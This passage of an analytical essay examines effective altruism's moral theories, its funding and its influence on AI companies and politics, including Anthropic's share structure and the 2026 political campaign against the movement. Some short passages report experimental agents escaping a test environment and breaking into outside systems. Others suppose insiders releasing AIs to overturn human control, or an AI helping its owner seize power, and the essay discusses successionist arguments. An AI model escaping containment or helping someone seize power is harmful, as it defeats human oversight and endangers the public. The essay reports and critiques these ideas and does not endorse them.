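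Effective altruists mostly replied that Bankman-Fried had reasoned badly. MacAskill pointed to a passage in *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, where he had warned that naive calculations in favour of doing harm are almost never correct in practice. Holden Karnofsky had written in September 2022 that maximising anything is perilous, and that the movement depended on its members not taking the idea too far. These warnings draw on an old utilitarian distinction between what makes an act right and how people should decide what to do. An act may be right because of its consequences, but people who try to estimate the consequences of each lie will often get them wrong, usually in their own favour, so they will do more good by being honest.

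Some invented figures show why this is a reasonable reply. Suppose an honest founder can expect to give away $10 billion. Secretly using customers' deposits would let him give $15 billion if it works. If it fails he gives nothing, and customers lose $8 billion. With p as the chance of success, and a customer's dollar counted the same as a charity's, cheating does better only if

15p − 8(1 − p) > 10,

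which means p must exceed 78%. If exposure would also cost other charities $20 billion in lost donations, p must exceed 88%. Few secret frauds on that scale have such good odds, so a careful utilitarian stays honest.

Critics answer that this makes honesty depend on a number estimated by the person who wants to cheat. A founder who has won every bet so far may well believe that p is 95%. The result also depends on his other estimates. If he thinks that a dollar spent on existential risk does a thousand times as much good as a dollar in a customer's account, the customers' losses barely count, and he needs only a 67% chance of success. A side constraint against theft would not depend on any of these estimates. For this reason the warnings from MacAskill and Karnofsky are most useful to people who already treat honesty as more than a good policy. Greaves and MacAskill do treat some constraints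 that way when they refuse to justify the guillotine by its long-run results, but by Ellison's account a pure maximiser can regard the same warnings as a rationalisation.

### From impartiality to successionism

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks argues against total utilitarianism by discussing a gamble that nobody has yet taken.

1. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and do not care whose it is. They give no priority to their own family, country or species.
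2. If AIs can feel pleasure and pain, their wellbeing counts as much as ours.
3. AIs might feel far more pleasure than people can, need less energy for it, and exist in far greater numbers.
4. They would then be real versions of the "utility monster", a creature that Robert Nozick imagined in order to embarrass utilitarians. It gains so much from whatever it consumes that total welfare is highest when everyone else gives it everything.
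5. Utilitarians should therefore want resources to go to AIs, even if no people are left.

The conclusion is a form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Hendrycks distinguishes it from the successionism of some accelerationists, who value intelligence, complexity or energy use more than happiness and regard replacement as the next stage of evolution. He quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said that human extinction would be OK if people were really holding the universe back. He also attributes to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, the opinion that digital life is the natural and desirable next step. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, that attribution comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection of an argument at a birthday party in 2015.

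Hendrycks fears what utilitarians in AI companies would do if they had to choose between human control and greater total happiness, though he does not claim that they want people to die out. If voters decided to keep humans in control of every part of society, a utilitarian might see this as a lock-in that wastes most of the happiness the future could hold, and might release AIs able to overturn the decision, accepting some risk of extinction.

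Hendrycks offers little evidence that anyone thinks like this. He cites Matthew Adelstein's argument for handing control to philosophically reflective AIs, which is close to what he fears, but publishing an argument is very different from releasing a rogue system. He also cites Tom Davidson of Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single human dictator. A person can think one of those would be worse without wanting either.

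In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on their forum, effective altruists were less hostile to the essay than one might expect. The person who posted it called it well informed and thought the movement needed an answer. One commenter pointed out that a successionist has no reason to hurry, because an AI built before anyone knows how to align it would pursue arbitrary goals and might produce no happiness at all. Another found it odd to accuse effective altruists of indifference to extinction when they are almost obsessed with preventing it, and complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality only because he dislikes its conclusions, as slave owners might have done.

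The same commenter said that a utilitarian could favour human survival out of doubt about whether AIs have any wellbeing. Many real utilitarians do, but this doubt is a weaker reason to keep humans alive than it seems. Suppose an AI, if conscious, would get 1,000 times as much wellbeing as a person from the same resources, but there is only a 1% chance that it is conscious. Its expected wellbeing is still ten times the person's. A strict maximiser would hand over the resources and accept a 99% chance that nobody would be left in the universe to enjoy them. Bankman-Fried's bet has the same structure and much better odds. A utilitarian who refuses has to dislike risk for its own sake, give some weight to another moral theory, or think it likely that AIs would suffer.

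### What Shulman and Bostrom wrote

The main academic text behind the charge is *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020). Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more wellbeing out of resources than people do, such as running faster, copying themselves using few resources and never getting bored with pleasure. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

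Hendrycks accurately quotes Shulman and Bostrom as writing that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world of digital "super-beneficiaries" than in one of "life as we know it". But that sentence describes what would follow from certain facts, and they warn in the next paragraph that caring only about one side could be disastrous for the other. Hendrycks also says they renamed the utility monster to make it more palatable. They did rename it, and an earlier draft of theirs still had "utility monsters" in its abstract, but the reason they give is that the old term is pejorative and might offend the beings it describes. A sceptical reader may find that reason no more reassuring than the one Hendrycks suggests.

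Hendrycks is less fair about the compromise Shulman and Bostrom propose. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a split in which humans keep 0.01%. Hendrycks says the split leaves people in a terrarium, but Shulman and Bostrom assume that digital minds would make the world richer by many orders of magnitude. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything humanity owns today. They suggest the split would be 99.99% as good as the best option for a total utilitarian and perhaps 90% as good for ordinary people. The 90% figure is a guess and doesn't account for power. People who owned a hundred times more but had no say in how the world was run might not feel 90% satisfied, and Shulman and Bostrom note that under majority rule digital minds would soon control taxation and property law.

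In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom write that from a "simple utilitarian perspective" we ought to give super-beneficiaries everything and "let humanity perish" once we are no longer useful. Hendrycks does not quote this sentence, though it supports him better than the ones he does quote. Shulman and Bostrom do not endorse the conclusion, and they go on to look for ways to protect people, such as creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold human rights and property. But they agree with Hendrycks about what simple utilitarianism requires.

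*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that utilitarians are not the only people whose principles would cause trouble in a world of conscious software. If every citizen has a right to an equal basic income, and digital citizens can copy themselves in minutes, the payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. If everyone has a vote and the freedom to reproduce, humans become a tiny minority. A liberal democrat would have to restrict somebody's rights to prevent these outcomes. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, points out that the paper conflates Nozick's monster, a single being that outweighs a million people, with a population of a billion digital minds that each count as much as one person. It is much harder to say why the interests of that population should lose.

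Hendrycks has better support for a related complaint, that the field's vocabulary can conceal the loss of humanity. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines existential risk as a threat to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI. A debate on the effective altruists' forum, *Discussion Thread*, uses "we" in the same sense, on the grounds that most of the value in the future probably lies in worlds with flourishing digital minds. By this definition, it would not be an existential catastrophe if happy AIs replaced every human. Most people who hear that effective altruists work to prevent existential risk would be surprised by this.

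### How many people hold these views

Hendrycks relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 10% of people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity on moral grounds, expecting AI to be better than we are, and about 5% would accept it on evolutionary grounds, expecting AI to be fitter to survive. These figures are one well-connected person's impressions, and the essay doesn't report a sample, question wording or margin of error. They could be too high, because Critch works on extinction and may meet an unusual number of people with strong opinions about it, or too low, because people with such opinions have reason to hide them. An employee of the AI company xAI who posted accelerationist views announced soon afterwards that he no longer worked there.

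Hendrycks also infers too much from the 10% figure. He cites it to show that utilitarian thinking is more common among AI leaders, but it is Critch's estimate for AI professionals in general. People who expect AI to be "morally superior" also need not be utilitarians, since they might expect it to be wiser, kinder or more honest. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, says that few people want humanity to step aside, but that they hold positions of great influence. If he is right, a better percentage would not help much in judging the danger, which depends on what a few people with access to the most powerful systems believe.

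In the effective altruism movement's own 2019 survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities, roughly 70% of those who answered the question identified with utilitarianism and about another 10% with some other form of consequentialism. In the survey of philosophers that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter are consequentialists of any kind. So utilitarians were a large majority of the movement, at least in 2019, and its defenders cannot dismiss the label as a caricature. But the respondents were volunteers choosing from a short list of theories, and the survey didn't ask whether they would break a promise, or replace humanity, if a utilitarian calculation favored it. Someone who ticks "utilitarian" may mean only that consequences matter most and suffering is bad wherever it happens.

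Hendrycks wants the US government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" once companies can automate more of their research. The fear of insiders is reasonable, since a single employee could do irreversible harm by releasing a dangerous system. But judging employees by their moral philosophy is a poor way to prevent this. It would miss anyone willing to lie, including the accelerationists who already keep quiet, and it would exclude many people whose utilitarianism makes them work harder to prevent extinction. Companies can instead require several people to approve any release and record who has access to a model, which works regardless of what employees believe. These rules also leave people free to hold unpopular views, including successionism, and a pluralist should care about that freedom.

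### Eigenism

Hendrycks offers a replacement theory. In Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, each person, community or AI should maximise

S = Σ c × w,

where w is the wellbeing of each being and c is how strongly that being is connected to the one doing the valuing. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same c. Eigenists choose something in between, based on how much of their own "pattern" of memories, values and relationships another being carries. If several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they divide the credit for it.

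Suppose half of your pattern is yours alone, 20% is private history you share with your spouse, and 30% is a culture you share with 300 million people. Then you count for about 60%, your spouse for 10%, and each compatriot for a billionth.

This division of credit is meant to rule out replacement. If every member of a community has a wellbeing of 10, the community's score is 10. Suppose a vast number of barely happy AIs then join, each with a wellbeing of 1, and share only the 30% of the community's pattern that is general knowledge and language. However many join, they can take over at most that 30%, so the score can fall no lower than 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. Under total utilitarianism, by contrast, enough barely happy AIs would outweigh any number of flourishing people.

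The formula fails, though, against the AIs that Hendrycks fears most. If the new AIs are blissful, with a wellbeing of 1,000, the score rises to 307. If the people then die out, it falls only to 300, which is thirty times the score when there were only people. Even AIs that shared 2% of the pattern would score 20, twice as much as the people. An eigenist community would still prefer to keep its human members if it could, but so would most utilitarians, and the complaint against utilitarians was about what they would do if forced to choose. Hendrycks replies that a utility monster has no connection to the community at all, but this is hard to believe of systems trained on nearly everything people have written.

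The paper also has an optional version that uses the logarithm of wellbeing for irreplaceable beings. Death takes wellbeing to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no gain to others could justify killing such a being. This protection would work like an absolute right, but it disappears in the full formula, which adds 1 to wellbeing before taking the logarithm in order to handle suffering as well, so that death counts as zero.

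The most common objection is that care weighted by connection could excuse prejudice. Hendrycks says that sharing a race gives a negligible reason for concern, because billions of people share any such trait and each gets very little credit for it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (Matthew Adelstein, whom Hendrycks criticises) objects in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* that it should give no reason at all. The paper's own estimates make the problem worse. Strangers all have tiny weights, so a tiny difference can decide who gets help. A stranger from one's own culture counts about 12 times as much as a foreign one, so an eigenist should save one compatriot before 11 foreigners. And because rare traits earn more credit, members of small groups have the strongest reason to favour each other. If 1% of your pattern is a heritage that you share with a million people, each of them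 counts over a thousand times as much as an ordinary compatriot.

| Who | Weight in Hendrycks's estimates |
|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| AI companion, if conscious | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |
| All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together | 0.0049 |

Hendrycks calls these figures illustrative, and different assumptions would change them. He also says that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, because cruelty damages their reputation and the norms that protect everyone. But a commenter on the effective altruists' forum noticed that the dog counts for about three-quarters as much as all the foreigners on Earth combined. It would take a very large correction to make that agree with common sense, which Eigenism is supposed to capture. Most people who put their children first think that parents have special duties and that everyone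 has rights, not that foreigners hardly matter.

Shulman and Bostrom had considered this kind of theory six years earlier. They noted that states already favour their own citizens, and that something similar might justify favouring humans over digital minds. But they warned that people have used such principles to defend racial oppression, and that the principle would not exclude AIs that become part of our lives as advisers, colleagues or assistants. The second warning applies to Hendrycks's table, in which a conscious AI companion counts for 14 times as much as all foreign strangers combined.

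He welcomes such ties because an AI with a long private history with one person would have its own reasons to protect that person. By the same reasoning, it would have almost no reason to protect anyone else. If the person were a president or the head of an AI company, the AI's loyalty could help that person seize power, and the AI would give little weight to the strangers who suffered as a result.

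## Money, influence and accountability

Critics also object to effective altruists as a group, whatever moral theory they hold. They say that effective altruists are few, alike and unelected, and have far too much say in how companies and governments handle dangerous technology. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this charge early. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022), she described the movement as "an overwhelmingly white male group" whose ideas were driving AI research, and blamed it for a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

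### Who the members are

The movement's own survey largely supports Gebru's description. According to Forlini, 68.8% of respondents in 2024 were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, and their average age was 32.4. People chose whether to answer, so the figures may overrepresent the most engaged members.

The US Congress that took office in January 2025 was about 72% male and 74% white, much like the movement. But its members are much older and more evenly split between left and right, and voters can remove them. The charge against the movement is therefore weaker on race and sex than on politics and accountability. A group that leans so heavily left may miss objections that would be obvious to conservatives, the kind of error Cremer and Kemp expect from people with similar backgrounds.

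A survey of members also doesn't show much about who makes the decisions. Most effective altruists give away part of their salary or help run a student group, and have no influence on AI policy. A few large donors, the heads of some organisations and certain employees of AI companies have nearly all the influence. Even if half the members were women, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna would still provide most of the money at the movement's largest funder.

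### How much money there is and where it goes

William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, claims in the magazine Compact that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. He does not name the six or give a source, so the figure is unconfirmed. Such totals can also count the same money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving has funded charities that GiveWell recommends, so adding the two organisations' figures together may double-count some grants.

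*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025. Even if the $1.25 billion figure is right, it is only about 0.2% of that total. Effective altruists are minor donors overall, but they can dominate a field that few others fund. The $196 million that Open Philanthropy had granted for AI risks by the end of 2021 is less than a large cancer charity spends in a year, yet it paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Researchers in such a small field depend heavily on one funder's opinion of them, which helps to explain the nervous reception of Cremer and Kemp's paper.

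AI has received a fairly small share of the movement's money. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruist donors gave about $416 million in 2019, of which 44% went to global health, 13% to farm animals, and 10% each to AI and biosecurity. This fits Zachary Robinson's claim about the movement's spending, though AI's share may well have grown since 2019. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists less famous projects, such as early funding for campaigns to build more housing, bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides, and the removal of lead from paint.

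Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* nevertheless accuses the movement of attracting people with charities for the global poor and then turning to AI doom. The spending figures are evidence against this, but members see a change in where people work and what they care about. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on their forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only AI safety people. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes that members take on neglected problems of a world with advanced AI, including the concentration of power, rather than let the movement fade away or return to its older causes.

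Olvera, too, thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement, with its own training programmes and many recruits who never cared about effective altruism. She may be right, but the separation makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. An AI safety group that shares funders and staff with effective altruists can truthfully say it does not belong to their movement, and effective altruists can say they do not control it.

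### Influence on governments

In October 2023 Politico reported that a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers had "taken over" Washington. The article's main example was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded. Horizon paid the salaries of fellows who worked on technology policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico also reported that RAND, a research institute that has long advised the US government, had received Open Philanthropy grants and helped the Biden administration prepare its 2023 executive order on AI.

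The American Association for the Advancement of Science has lent experts to Congress since 1973, and members often have nobody on their staff who understands a technical bill. Horizon's critics objected because its money came from a foundation with strong opinions about laws that Horizon's fellows might help to write. Even a fellow who gives honest advice may owe the job to a programme that selects people who share its funder's concerns.

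Critics disagreed about whom the effective altruist network was helping. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) accused it of creating policies that favoured Silicon Valley, while Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) accused effective altruists of a planned campaign to make the government slow Silicon Valley down. Wang's article, in the student-run Stanford Review, describes a web of political action committees, foundations, research groups and advocates. Such coordination is normal in politics, including among environmentalists and gun owners. It becomes objectionable if the groups pretend to be independent of one another or hide who funds them.

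The influence also proved easy to reverse. The fellows and researchers had helped to shape Biden's order, but President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025.

### Influence inside the companies

Effective altruists have a more lasting presence at the AI companies, above all at Anthropic. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains that his new job is to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's widely used AI model.

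Effective altruists once shared formal control of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky, which he held until 2021. By November 2023, two of the board's six members had ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several of the movement's best-known organisations. They voted with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The board's only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

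Later evidence suggests that OpenAI's board removed Altman mainly because it had lost trust in him, and not, as many people assumed, because effective altruists wanted to stop a dangerous technology. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had given inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who was not regarded as an effective altruist. A law firm that reviewed the removal for OpenAI's new board also blamed a breakdown of trust. It found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision, and that Altman's conduct had not required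 his removal. The new board had an interest in an uncontroversial finding, but Sutskever's testimony largely supports the firm's account of the cause.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but could not use it against the wishes of the staff and the largest investor. This should somewhat reassure people who fear a takeover of AI by effective altruists, but not those who hoped that a board could restrain an AI company.

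### Who controls Anthropic

The same question arises at Anthropic. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to register shares for sale to the public, describes two special shares that carry most of the power but no right to profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one of these shares and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder business, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors hold the other 49.9% of the vote and generally cannot change the result. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains two limits on the founders. If most of them cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's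 shares, and it disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but this would not reduce their control. A founder keeps a say over the special share by retaining 2% of the ordinary shares they held when the company went public, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so keeping 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offer price, would be enough.

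Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its membership has moved away from effective altruism. The first five trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, included Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Of those five, only Neil Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, remains. The other current trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; the physicist Christopher Stubbs; and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; one seat is empty.

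A political pluralist would probably object to this arrangement whoever the trustees were. It protects the company's mission from investors who want only profit, as intended, but it leaves control of a technology that could affect everyone with about a dozen people whom the public cannot remove.

### What the flotation could pay for

Émile Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Dario Amodei would dispute that description, since eNCA reports that he now distances himself from effective altruism. Two months before Anthropic's flotation, Torres predicted in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that the flotation would bring the movement billions of dollars. That prediction is easier to assess than the description.

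Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It has three channels for giving stock away. The table values the stock in all three at the offer price, using figures from Canelakes, who takes the estimate of staff pledges from TechCrunch.

| Channel | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
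| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | A company that Anthropic owns | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Staff pledges and the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mainly the employees | Many cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | The filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable" |

Together these come to nearly $250 billion, about 200 times what Thibeau says the six grantmakers gave in 2025. Not all of it will go to causes that effective altruists favour. The Public Benefit Fund may support ordinary non-profits or pay cash directly to groups of people, including workers affected by AI. But if only a tenth of the staff money reached the movement's causes, spread over ten years, it would still add about $660 million a year, roughly half of Thibeau's figure for 2025. Torres is very likely right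 that the movement will become much richer, provided that the share price holds up.

Whether this is bad depends on how people spend the money. Peter Singer told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that the windfall was a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Torres expects waste and hypocrisy, and recalls that Effective Ventures bought a manor house near Oxford for what Torres puts at $18.5 million. Torres also cites a whistleblower who said that MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote *What We Owe the Future* while he was publicly describing how much of his income he gave away. These are fair criticisms of people who tell others to count every dollar, but they don't justify keeping billions from malaria charities. A more serious worry is that so few people would decide where the money goes. A few thousand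 employees of one company, many with similar views, could soon have more to give than most of the world's largest foundations.

### Too close to the industry, or too powerful

Williams thinks effective altruists are too close to the AI companies to stop them, and wants the lead taken instead by humanists, people who insist that the future should stay in human hands. Anthropic's matching scheme shows how a conflict of interest could affect even unselfish people. The company adds three shares for every one that a long-serving employee pledges to charity, so an employee who pledges $1 million of stock directs $4 million to charity. If Congress passed a strict law and the share price halved, the charities would lose $2 million. The employee might oppose the law for the charities' sake alone. Charities that hope to receive some of the money have a similar reason to stay quiet.

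There is some evidence that money has not kept these people from speaking out. Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government block his own company's models, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's S-1 plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, and as treating recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan. A company that supports restraint only if its rivals accept it too may be sincere, but until they do, its conduct is hard to distinguish from that of a company that wants to win.

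In *EA Safety*, Venkatesh Rao (2026), an essayist who has known many rationalists for almost two decades, uses the name "EA formation" for a wide network that includes philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety research and parts of the AI industry. He fears the network's strength more than its weakness. He likes many of its members and thinks their stated aims are mostly good, but he finds them skilled at expressing doubt within a model and poor at doubting the model itself. They will argue over whether a risk is 60% or 80%, but seldom ask whether someone from another tradition sees something a probability can't capture. Rao thinks this was harmless in a philosophical club, but now that the network directs careers, institutions and capital, he wants other powers to check and balance it.

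Rao's definition is so broad that it could cover almost anyone who works on AI safety, including people who would reject every premise of effective altruism. This makes the network look more united than it is. His point about models is better and applies to the estimates of future lives behind strong longtermism. It applies less to MacAskill's work on moral uncertainty, which is an attempt to doubt the framework itself. Rao might answer that MacAskill still does this by assigning probabilities.

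Williams and Rao can both be right. Effective altruists have been very successful at getting their concerns discussed and placing members in important jobs, but much less successful at making a company act against its commercial interests. The failed dismissal of Altman fits both descriptions.

### Replies and rival money

Effective altruists often answer that nobody is in charge. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP in an article republished by eNCA that having no leader is a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Members do disagree, about AI as much as anything else. Olvera describes those who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone as a loud minority, and notes that MacAskill was disappointed by the best-known book making that case. This is a good reply to the accusation of conspiracy, but it does not answer the complaint about accountability,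 because a movement without leaders can still have a few dominant funders whom members cannot vote out.

Another reply is that opponents of AI regulation are at least as rich as effective altruists, and no more accountable to the public. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. But this also supports Williams's argument, because AI companies or their investors and executives funded both sides. A voter who disagreed with both would have struggled to match either side's spending.

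### Reforms since 2022

The collapse of FTX led effective altruists to examine how they ran their organisations. In January 2023 a group of anonymous members published "Doing EA Better", a long list of proposals, on the movement's forum. They wanted less dependence on a few very rich donors, fuller disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a move to collective decisions about funding within five years.

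Most of the reforms the movement adopted were conventional. Effective Ventures brought in new trustees, agreed to hand over about $27 million to the FTX bankruptcy estate, and put the manor house up for sale. It also decided to split up so that organisations such as 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism would each have their own board. This removed an obvious weakness, because the same two boards had been legally responsible for several groups that were supposed to form independent opinions. Open Philanthropy changed its name in 2025 as part of an effort to work with more donors, which may in time make it less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

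Members gained very little power over money. Since 2023 the forum has held a yearly "donation election", in which users vote on how to divide a fund among charities. The fund has been worth tens of thousands of dollars, while the large grantmakers decide on hundreds of millions without a vote. The grantmakers can reasonably reply that a vote of members would give the decision to the same young, left-leaning and mostly male group that critics already consider unrepresentative. Citizens' assemblies like those Cremer and Kemp recommend would avoid this problem, but no major funder has given one control of a substantial budget.

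Thibeau wants Congress to act instead, by requiring disclosure of the grantmaking networks behind AI companies that matter to national security. Private foundations in the United States must already publish their grants. Donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend gifts, need not reveal which donor was behind a particular gift and have no minimum yearly payout. Canelakes expects such funds to hold some of the Anthropic employees' shares. A law that made large political or policy grants from these funds traceable would let the public see who paid for them. It could apply equally to people who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up, though some donors would lose privacy that they value for good reasons.

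## The political campaign of 2026 and what the public wants

Thibeau's proposal was part of a wider campaign. During 2026, officials in the Trump administration and their allies in business and the press began to attack effective altruists by name. They described fear of extinction as the obsession of a small and powerful clique. Pollsters have asked the public directly whether it shares that fear, which is a separate question from whether effective altruists are powerful.

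### How the government came to attack effective altruists

The quarrel began over a contract to supply Anthropic's model Claude to the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and fire on targets without human control, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage US systems. Hegseth blamed effective altruism, accusing it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Forlini). In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, finding that they probably punished Anthropic for its speech, but an appeals court in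 Washington let a related order stand while the case continued.

The argument intensified over the summer. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems. Wang puts the number of agents at more than 1,200. On 23 July members of Congress introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, and the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared the following week.

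Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then called on the leading companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

The administration answered within days. On 14 September Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Around the same time, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". In a memo, the White House accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, argued that organisations tied to the movement form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that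 pushes for tougher regulation, eNCA reports.

The line about shrimp has some basis. A few effective altruists fund work to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, because people kill them in enormous numbers and hardly anyone else spends money on them. But this is a judgement about where an extra donation does the most good, and it doesn't require anyone to neglect their children. Someone who takes the Giving What We Can pledge still has 90% of their income to spend on their family and themselves.

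According to Forlini, opponents of regulation hoped the campaign would discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to new laws, because they feared that a slowdown would let China catch up and would hurt a stock market that depends heavily on AI companies. This is a reporter's reading of the officials' motives, but it fits the timing. The Pentagon's complaint in February was about a contract, and by September the officials were also attacking people who had nothing to do with the contract but wanted new laws.

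Wang makes the most detailed case that the warnings were a planned operation. He traces the leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, one of two non-profits that helped organise the employees' letter, to groups connected with effective altruism. One of them, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Wang also notes that two congressmen, one from each party, who introduced AI bills on 23 July had taken donations connected with Anthropic.

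These ties show that people who worry about AI know and fund one another, but they are weak evidence of a plot. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed, so the FTX money reveals little about him. A real break-in prompted the bills, and the two companies involved had disclosed it themselves.

### Sankar's charge of a vanguard

The most developed attack came from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. His article in The Free Press, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who thought they understood where history was going and could therefore force everyone else to comply. Effective altruists, he writes, fund and staff both the institutions that build AI and those that want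 to govern it. He thinks that although they disagree about much of the future, they share the view that ordinary Americans should not control it.

There is a serious argument behind Sankar's extravagant language and the even harsher phrase that Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Attempted Coup'*. If advanced AI is as important as effective altruists believe, then whoever decides when companies may build it, and who may use it, will have extraordinary power. Many of the people who build the technology, warn about it and draft rules for it come from a single social circle. This can be dangerous even if all of them are honest, because people who sincerely believe that the whole human future is at stake will easily conclude that other people's objections matter less. If they are wrong, voters cannot dismiss them, and people who never shared their moral views will have lost the benefits of a technology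 that might have cured their diseases.

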